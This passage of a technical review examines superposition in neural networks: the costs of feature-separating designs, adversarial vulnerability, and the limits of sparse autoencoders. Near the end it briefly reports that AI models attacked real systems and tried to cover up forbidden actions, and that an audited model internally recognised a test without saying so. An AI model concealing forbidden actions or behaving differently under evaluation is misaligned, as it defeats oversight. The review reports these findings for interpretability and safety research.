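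| Distillation (Sarkar and Deka) | Width, with depth fixed | Loss | No measure of overlap in the students; parameters fell with width |
| Loss and width (Liu and colleagues; Liu and Gore) | Nothing; they compared existing models | Loss, and overlap in the output head | Other mechanisms give similar curves |
| Compound words (Gurnee and colleagues) | Nothing for these neurons | Joint responses of neurons | No test of whether sharing lowers the loss |
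| Gradients (Sun and colleagues) | Width and depth together | Loss and the model's response to its input | F doesn't isolate superposition |
| Dictionary size (Templeton and colleagues) | The dictionary, not the model | Live latents | The count depends on the dictionary |

The distillation experiment ranks first because of its design, although its results are not decisive. It shows that a narrower model performs worse, as it must if capacity pressure exists, but not that the model responds by packing its features more tightly. To help test this, researchers could train sparse autoencoders on each of the five students, check which of the teacher's features remain, and measure whether those features overlap more in narrower students. They would also need students with equal numbers of parameters but different widths to separate the effect of width from that of model size.

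## What it costs to train models with separated features

Making a model narrower makes it perform worse. If the second half of step 5 is right, a model should also perform worse if it keeps its width but its features can no longer share dimensions. Researchers have tried to separate features by changing the activation function, deleting most of the weights, splitting neurons, and sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Some of the resulting models did worse than ordinary ones and some did better, partly because the comparisons held different resources fixed.

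### Four budgets

A comparison can hold at least four things equal. Width is the number of neurons or channels in a layer. Total parameters include every weight, even those fixed at zero, while nonzero parameters leave those out. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, which largely determines what a model costs to train and run. In an ordinary dense layer, where nearly every weight is nonzero, all four rise together. Most methods of separating features break this link. The table compares four layers that each read 1,000 numbers, on a chip that cannot skip multiplications by zero:

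| Layer | Neurons | Total weights | Nonzero weights | Multiplications per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Same width, three quarters of the weights set to zero | 1,000 | 1 million | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Four times as wide, each neuron reading a quarter of the numbers | 4,000 | 4 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Four blocks of 1,000 neurons, one block used per example | 4,000 | 4 million | 4 million | 1 million |

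The third layer has the same number of nonzero weights as the dense one but needs four times the compute. The fourth needs the same compute but four times the memory.

Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition by comparing how well a layer reconstructs its features with how well the best perpendicular arrangement does at the same width. If superposition helps at all by this measure, separating the features must make reconstruction worse, because the layer has to drop some of them. But developers pay for compute and memory, and width matters to them only because it affects those. A model with separated features could therefore do worse at equal width and still match an ordinary model at equal compute.

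### An activation function that favours single neurons

The first large attempt changed almost none of these budgets. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax turns this list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Each input is then multiplied by its own share. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out as four quarters. A feature on one neuron therefore keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

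Models with this function had neurons that seemed much easier to interpret, but they performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed this drop. At every size tested, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model with LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times as large. The new function slowed training by less than 1%.

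To measure interpretability, the researchers examined 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on the text that activated each neuron most strongly, and called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of those activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. This may be because neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

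The LayerNorm may have restored performance by allowing superposition again. If SoLU shrinks a whole pattern of activations because it is spread out, the LayerNorm scales it back up. One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples and found that, after the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the idea that the model carried other features in small activations, which the LayerNorm then enlarged.

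SoLU alone is therefore the better test of how much separating features hurts performance, and it hurt performance a lot. Elhage and colleagues call the recovery with LayerNorm the first real evidence for superposition, "albeit circumstantial". It is circumstantial because they had added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may explain some of the improvement. They later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability because it covered only each neuron's strongest activations.

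### Setting almost all the weights to zero

A more drastic method limits the connections between neurons by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code this way. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons or channels.

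To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These parts and their connections form a circuit, and the measure is the number of connections per circuit, averaged over the tasks.

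Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. Deleting only the small circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the model relies on them.

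The circuits also made it possible to predict mistakes. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

### What the sparsity costs

Whether this method raises the loss depends on what is held fixed. Making a model sparser with total parameters fixed gave smaller circuits but raised the loss. Making the model larger with the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and lowered the loss.

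The second result makes sense because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. Specifying the positions of 10 million nonzero weights takes about 8 bits per weight in a model with a billion possible positions, and about 11 bits in a model with 10 billion. The larger model can therefore express more functions with the same number of nonzero weights, and each of its neurons has fewer connections to trace.

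The first result is weaker evidence for step 5 than it looks. Setting weights to zero in a network of fixed size both prevents some sharing and removes information the weights could have held, and either could raise the loss. Adler and Shavit's counting argument implies that a network that had to store many arbitrary associations would perform worse without that information, even if its features never overlapped.

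Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for this can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the others together can do about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights do not form solid blocks. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the chip treats the matrix as dense, 99.9% of its multiplications are by zero.

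Training takes further compute and memory. The method calculates gradients for all the zero weights to determine which should become nonzero, and the optimiser keeps running averages for them too. Many neurons in the finished models never activate, which wastes more compute.

Better software and training methods could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to disappear. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to route each weight to the right place. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. So far, they have also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

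The compute penalty is specific to this way of separating features. It doesn't measure how much a model gains from superposition, because dense models also benefit from hardware designed for them. The method also didn't separate features completely. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of neurons may be useful even in a sparse model, or that the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders can have millions of latents.

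### Whether the small circuits are real

The comparison also depends on whether a small circuit is a fair measure of interpretability. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

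However, the search could find circuits for things the model does not do. In one task, the model had to continue a phrase about a named character with "he" or "she", and a circuit of around 10 parts was enough. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense as English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts with over 95% accuracy.

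Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. When the two people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. These circuits had apparently learned to choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which was not how the full model did the task.

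Drori set deleted parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. Drori concludes that the problem lies in the search, not necessarily in sparse training. Gao and colleagues used the same search on sparse and dense models, so its flaws could explain the 16-fold gap only if they affected the two kinds of model differently. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a more reliable search. The dense baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be, since Arora and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as the features of sparse autoencoders.

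Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain one weight at a time, without using tasks or circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python rules to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule was true. They accepted the rule if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to be false for at least half of the text, so that it could not pass by being true almost everywhere.

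The table shows the share of nonzero weights with an acceptable rule. Under the strictest test, a rule was acceptable only if its average score across ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
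| Dense, simple stories (from Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarise the result for sparse models as 12% to 31% of weights. The sparse models do better on every test, and the gap grows as the tests get stricter. This supports the claim that weight sparsity makes models easier to understand, without relying on the search that Drori criticised. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The two story models share an architecture but were not matched for loss, so comparing them doesn't show how much the improvement raises the loss.

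The rules are mostly simple checks on one token. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but it has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. Rules that depend on meaning, or on something much earlier in the text, are hard to write as short Python functions, so the method probably misses some weights that have a clear purpose.

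### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* that splitting a network's neurons into more specialised ones can improve its performance, as long as the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. Separating features therefore does not always reduce performance.

They replaced a trained neuron with two or four copies and divided its inputs among them so that no two copies received the same input. Each copy also needs output weights, so they removed the smallest weights in the network to restore the original total. They then continued training both the split network and the original.

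The first task used a logical formula with a known structure, 32 on/off inputs grouped into eight clauses of four. The network had to say whether any clause had all four inputs on. With only eight neurons, an ordinary network got 78.7% of the answers right. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Random splits help because they make two clauses unlikely to share a neuron. Two clauses of four inputs each interfere fully only if all eight inputs go to the same copy. Kong and colleagues calculate that splitting every neuron into α copies reduces the expected number of such collisions by a factor of about α⁷, or 128 when each neuron becomes two.

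The same arithmetic may explain why random splits did worse than careful ones. A random division of 32 inputs into two halves keeps the four inputs of a given clause together only about 10% of the time. With eight neurons, about 43% of clauses would have no neuron that receives all four of their inputs. A larger network is more likely to have at least one such neuron for each clause.

Splitting neurons also raised accuracy on image classification, but random splits did about as well as splits based on the network's own weights. Kong and colleagues think this may be because their method did not find the true features of the images. The gains were largest for narrow networks and shrank as the networks became wider, as expected under capacity pressure. They shrank less when the number of image classes grew along with the width. One network with 32 neurons, each split into four, matched the accuracy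 of an ordinary network with about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

After splitting, the total capacity of the features was higher, and the neurons' weights overlapped less. Some of the increase in capacity is expected, because a layer with more neurons has more capacity to divide among features. But width alone doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy, because networks with the same number of new neurons and nonzero weights, but with inputs that overlapped between copies, were generally less accurate.

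In these networks, spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons gives better accuracy and separation than connecting a few neurons densely. This agrees with the result for larger sparse transformers and with Jermyn and colleagues' earlier finding that more monosemantic networks had slightly lower loss when neurons were plentiful. It is also consistent with the claim that sharing helps at a fixed width, because the split networks are wider. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that any practical saving depends on how well the hardware handles zeros.

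### Using only some of the neurons at a time

A mixture of experts also has more neurons than it uses for any one input, and it suits existing hardware much better. The layer consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small learned router picks one or a few of them for each input. Each expert is dense, so the chip still multiplies full matrices. Developers already use this design in leading language models, including versions of Qwen and Gemini, because it provides more parameters for the same compute.

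Elhage and colleagues expected the advantage of sharing neurons between features to disappear if a network computed only its active neurons. A mixture of experts does this for whole blocks of neurons rather than individual ones.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea by adding experts to the toy model. It compared a dense layer of 20 dimensions with mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts that also had 20 dimensions in total. The dense layer represented the most features per dimension, and mixtures with more experts came closer to one feature per dimension. Features in different experts also cannot interfere with one another as features in the same layer do.

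Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models might be easier to interpret "without sacrificing performance". In their own experiments, though, the dense model used its extra superposition to reach a consistently lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, than mixture-of-experts models with the same total number of parameters. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

But that comparison puts the mixtures at a disadvantage, because they used only four or five of their 20 dimensions for each input. In a second set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues gave both designs the same number of active dimensions per input, so a mixture had more dimensions in total. With two features and one active dimension, the dense model dropped the second feature when features were common, while the mixture mostly kept it. The experts also overlapped their features less than the dense model.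 At roughly equal compute, the mixture therefore had less superposition and could represent more, although it needed more memory.

There is some evidence of the same effect in real language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used small sets of neurons to detect concepts, much as Gurnee and colleagues did. It reports that a single neuron from a mixture-of-experts model often detected a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons to do well. The gap between the two kinds of model was largest when the detector could use only one neuron.

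This test shows that many concepts have a neuron that matches them well, but not that each neuron has only one meaning, which Gurnee and colleagues warned is extremely hard to prove. A mixture of experts can also have more neurons, so a good match is more likely. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the view that performance and interpretability must conflict, because developers adopted this design to improve performance.

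Each expert is still a dense block that can contain superposition. Gao and colleagues would like to combine the two methods by making the experts' weights sparse. They expect that using only part of the model at a time would let it have more nonzero weights before it began computing with shared neurons.

### Whether overlap makes models easier to fool

Loss on ordinary inputs doesn't measure how well a model resists adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer, such as a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice. If overlap between features makes such attacks easier, separating the features would make the model more resistant to them, and an interpretable model would give up less performance overall than it seems from ordinary loss alone.

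The toy model shows how overlap could help an attacker. Suppose the attacker can change all the feature values slightly, as long as the squares of the changes add up to no more than ε². If every arrow has length one, the linear reading for feature i changes by

the sum, over every feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ)δⱼ

where δⱼ is the change to feature j. The attacker does best by making each δⱼ proportional to the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ. The reading then changes by ε/√Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the capacity of feature i. A feature with its own dimension can be moved by ε at most, and one with a ninth of a dimension by three times as much. The squared error from the attack is ε²/Cᵢ, so it rises in proportion to the number of features that share each dimension.

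In the models Elhage and colleagues trained, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Ordinary inputs seldom activate many overlapping features in a combination that causes errors, but an attacker can choose inputs that do.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classifier in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network had to compress this evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the rule for the correct class is known, they could check that an attack changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

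In this network, the best attack changes each input according to how its class direction lines up with the difference between the directions of the two competing classes. Attacks found by a standard search method matched this prediction closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is not very surprising, since the network is linear and the same formula would hold without superposition. Overlap between class directions lets evidence for unrelated classes affect the outcome. If all the class directions were perpendicular and equally long, only evidence for the two competing classes could change which of them scored higher, and that evidence would change the correct ranking in the same way.

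Stevinson and colleagues also found that an attack designed for one network worked on another more often when the two networks arranged their features similarly. As the arrangements converged, the success rate rose from 5% to 98%. This could help explain why attacks often transfer between real models. In image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer before the output, successful attacks had the structure the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause, so removing it might leave other weaknesses.

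Adversarial training, which makes a model robust by including attacks in its training data, can test the connection in the other direction. If overlap is a main cause of vulnerability, this training should push the model to reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that in toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they tested only whether changing robustness through adversarial training changes superposition, and found that it does. That doesn't show that removing superposition from ResNet18 would make it robust.

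Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a more mixed result. They trained sparse autoencoders on a network's activations and calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they calculated an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 10 if ten latents share the activation equally, and close to 1 if one latent has nearly all of it. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, this measure correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the known amount of superposition.

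Adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features while also making the network more robust, which is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Networks gained effective features on simple tasks when they had plenty of neurons, and lost them on harder tasks or when they had fewer neurons. This pattern held for several kinds of image classifier, including ResNet18.

The two studies may be less opposed than they seem. In a network with spare neurons, robust training could add features without making any of them overlap. F would still rise, because it depends on how activation is shared among latents, not on the angles between their directions. In a network without spare neurons, extra features would have to overlap with existing ones, and Bereska and colleagues found that robust training reduced the number of features in such networks. A direct test would be to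 separate a network's features without adversarial training, for example by splitting its neurons as Kong and colleagues did, and then attack both the original and the separated network.

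## Whether superposition prevents interpretation

Step 5 of the argument also includes the claim that sharing dimensions obstructs interpretation. Shared neurons are hard to read one at a time. But by definition some readout can recover features in superposition, and someone who knew that readout could work directly with the features instead of the neurons.

### Recovering sparse features from few dimensions

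The most hopeful evidence comes from compressed sensing. Suppose a layer stores n features along known directions, and at most k features are active on any input. Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed in 2006 that, with suitable directions, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every feature value exactly. The recovered values are the ones with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations.

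This takes a separate optimisation for every input, but a network's next layer starts by taking fixed weighted sums of its inputs. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how wide a layer must be for one linear readout to recover all n features to within an error ε, whichever k of them are active. They proved that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

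The widths differ because a linear readout uses the same weights on every input, so it cannot remove the interference from whichever other features are active. The optimisation finds all the active features together, so it can attribute each part of the activations to the right one. In a layer of width m, two nearly perpendicular directions typically add an error of about 1/√m to each other's readings. If k of these errors have the same sign, they add up to about k/√m, and keeping that below ε takes a width of about k²/ε².

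Choosing the directions more cleverly hardly helps. Garg and colleagues use a table that records how strongly each readout responds to each feature. It should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but its rank is at most m. If m is too small, every large enough block of the table must contain a sizeable off-diagonal error. By counting these errors, they show that at least one readout responds to each of 2k other features by more than ε/k in magnitude. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input with those k features active shifts the readout by more than ε.

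Such an unlucky input may never occur, though. The layer can be much narrower if the readout only has to succeed with high probability, as in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' guarantees for on/off features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derived a similar guarantee for graded values, which holds for any given combination of active features when the directions are random. The leaks partly cancel and add up to about √(k/m) instead of k/√m, so a width of order k log n is enough.

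The table gives these widths for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out constant factors:

| Readout | What it must handle | Width, 10 active features | Width, 20 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | every combination | 120 | 220 |
| Linear | a given combination, with high probability | 140 | 280 |
| Linear | every combination | 500 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 5,500 |

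The constants matter in practice. Without noise, Vompa's condition for keeping every error below ε with probability 1 − δ is a width of at least

(2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

By this condition, about 3,100 dimensions are enough for 20 active features out of a million, with errors below one half and a 1% chance of failure. For 300 active features, the figure is about 46,000, which is more than the width of a typical language model. Fewer dimensions may be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, it suggests that simple dot products may not read every feature in a crowded layer correctly at once.

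Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each reading hardly increases the number of features a layer can hold, if the readout must work for every combination of features. This limit applies to a network's next layer and to the usual sparse autoencoder, since each reads features with one weighted sum, a bias and an activation function. If the network itself reads a feature in one such step, an interpreter who knows the right weights can do the same. However, Vompa points out that a transformer could decode features gradually over several layers, which would let it use features that a standard autoencoder can't separate. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that also works in stages, making a first estimate and then using what the estimate fails to explain to correct it.

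### How a sparse autoencoder works

The results above assume that the interpreter knows the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them. It first computes the value of each latent from the layer's activations x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned bias. It then multiplies each value by a learned direction dᵢ and adds the results, along with a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

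|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Multiplying by the length |dᵢ| prevents the autoencoder from avoiding the second penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The autoencoder learns its latents without labels for what they should mean. When Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, they found latents for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, and more abstract ones for sarcasm and errors in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images of their concept, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The dictionary generally had to be larger to include latents for rarer concepts.

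Some latents seemed relevant to safety, including ones for deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because a model can represent lying without lying. They also say their set of features is incomplete, and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

In a later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), one learned feature accounted for most of a specific change in behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Pushing the activations against a single refusal feature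 raised accuracy to 93%. The result is preliminary and concerns a very simple task, but it shows that researchers can sometimes find a feature that usefully explains and changes a large model's behaviour despite superposition.

### Learning an unknown code

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Suppose a layer represents colour and shape with four perpendicular directions, one each for red, blue, square and circle. Every input has one colour and one shape, each with value 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction reconstructs every input exactly. Two latents are active on each input, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

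Four latents for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle also reconstruct every input exactly, with only one active at a time. If their directions have length one, the active latent has a value of √2, and the penalty is about 1.4λ. The second dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though the layer represents colour and shape separately and this dictionary has no latent for red.

Dividing "red" into red squares and red circles is a simple case of feature splitting, which can inflate the number of latents in a larger dictionary.

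A related failure is absorption. Suppose every input that activates "dog" also activates "animal". Using one latent for each feature would add a sparsity penalty of 2λ on such an input. If the "dog" latent points halfway between the two features, it can reconstruct the input by itself with a penalty of about 1.4λ, and the "animal" latent can stay at zero. The "animal" latent would still respond to cats and horses, so its strongest examples would look right, but someone using it to detect animals would miss every dog.

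Barez and colleagues also list instability as a problem with sparse autoencoders, because retraining one from different random weights can give different latents. This would be less troubling if each autoencoder found a different part of one larger set of features, but it could also mean that the activations allow several equally good descriptions. For such reasons, Shi and colleagues distinguish recovering a feature's value with a readout from identifying the feature's direction.

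### What the reconstruction leaves out

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, so the reconstruction missed up to 35%. The missing part could contain features the dictionary lacks, or structure that doesn't fit a sum of sparse directions.

One way to judge how much an autoencoder's reconstruction error matters is to replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Replacing several layers at once, as a study of whole circuits would require, could make the predictions even worse.

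The damage can look small on an ordinary scale because further reductions in loss take more compute as loss gets lower. Bushnaq notes that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The estimate depends on extrapolating how loss falls with compute, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the right curve for a given model is usually hard to find. Bushnaq's comment is also two years old, and newer autoencoders may do better. But a dictionary that omits this much can't support a complete account of a model, even if every latent in it is easy to understand.

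### How little a good score can mean

Researchers usually evaluate latents indirectly, for example by testing whether a written description of a latent predicts when it is active, or by changing the activations along its direction and seeing how the output changes. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests, which casts doubt on those tests.

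Random directions are very unlikely to match a network's features. Among a million random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. So if an autoencoder with nearly random directions can pass a test, passing that test doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the directions of the network's features.

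That doesn't mean trained autoencoders have learned nothing, since a random dictionary could do well on average and still lack the particular latent that restores the answers to harmful questions. But it does mean that a random dictionary is a necessary control, and that trained autoencoders should be judged by how much better they do at the same task.

### Features on curves

Some features may not correspond to a single direction. Earlier examples included months arranged in a circle and whole numbers represented by the sines and cosines of a few angles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, examines the geometry behind a counting task in a language model. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.

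Suppose a layer represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and a sparse autoencoder covers the circle with evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. With 12 latents, the reconstruction loses an average of about 2.3% of the point's squared length, and with 24 it loses about 0.6%. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so adding latents keeps improving the reconstruction, and each latent represents a shorter part of the year.

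Those latents would be easy to describe, but their number would be arbitrary and none would represent the time of year as a whole, whereas two coordinates describe the circle exactly.

### When the decoding tool is itself polysemantic

A paper from May 2026 argues that mixed latents are a predictable result of what autoencoders optimise. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an autoencoder with three quantities:

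- the rate, R, which is the average number of active latents;
- the distortion, D, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction; and
- the polysemanticity, P, which is the average of 1 − c² over the latents, where c is the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and the closest true concept.

P is zero if every latent points along a single concept. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes ½.

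Their first result is general. If an autoencoder has to keep P below a lower limit, the best achievable rate at a given distortion can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. This is true of any added constraint, so it doesn't show that the cost is ever large. To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the true concepts are on/off and perpendicular, that the autoencoder has no biases, and that its weights are simple combinations of whole concepts. For a fully monosemantic autoencoder,

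D + R = the average number of active concepts

Each active concept either uses a latent or adds one unit of error. A mixed latent can do better if concepts often occur together.

For example, suppose "dog" and "leash" are each active on 12% of inputs, and both are active on 10%. If an autoencoder has one latent and uses it for "dog", the reconstruction misses "leash" on 12% of inputs and the latent is active on 12%, so D + R = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. If the latent instead points halfway between the two concepts, it reconstructs both exactly when they occur together and has an error of ½ on the 4% of inputs where only one is active. It is active on 14% of inputs, so D + R is lower, at 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16.

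Mencattini and colleagues saw the same effect in training. In one toy experiment, an autoencoder had three latents for four concepts and could activate two latents at a time. Its directions were nearly monosemantic at first, then rotated into mixtures of concepts as the error fell. In another experiment, with 20 concepts in six dimensions, penalising mixed latents worsened the achievable rate and distortion.

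In the theory, the concepts are perpendicular, so the layer under study has no superposition and all the mixing arises in the tool. This reverses the usual picture, in which a polysemantic network needs a monosemantic dictionary to explain it. A researcher who finds a mixed latent therefore can't conclude that the network mixes those concepts.

The result doesn't rule out a good autoencoder. The extra loss can be zero if concepts rarely occur together, or if the autoencoder has enough latents and can activate enough of them. But allowing more latents makes splitting more likely. The right balance depends on which concepts occur together, and researchers don't know that for a real model.

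It is also hard to tell whether an autoencoder has struck that balance. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should meet, then tested commonly used measures against them on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed. A compute-intensive method that uses a language model to describe the latents did worse than far simpler ones.

### From complete explanations to text

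Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these interact, but now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

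Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the decision had other causes too. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team needed to know why. The decision is therefore evidence that full explanation is hard and slow, but not that superposition is the main reason.

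Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Both receive more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

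This method doesn't need a list of features or a direction for each one, so superposition is less of an obstacle to it. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle end up using wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on text-translation tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

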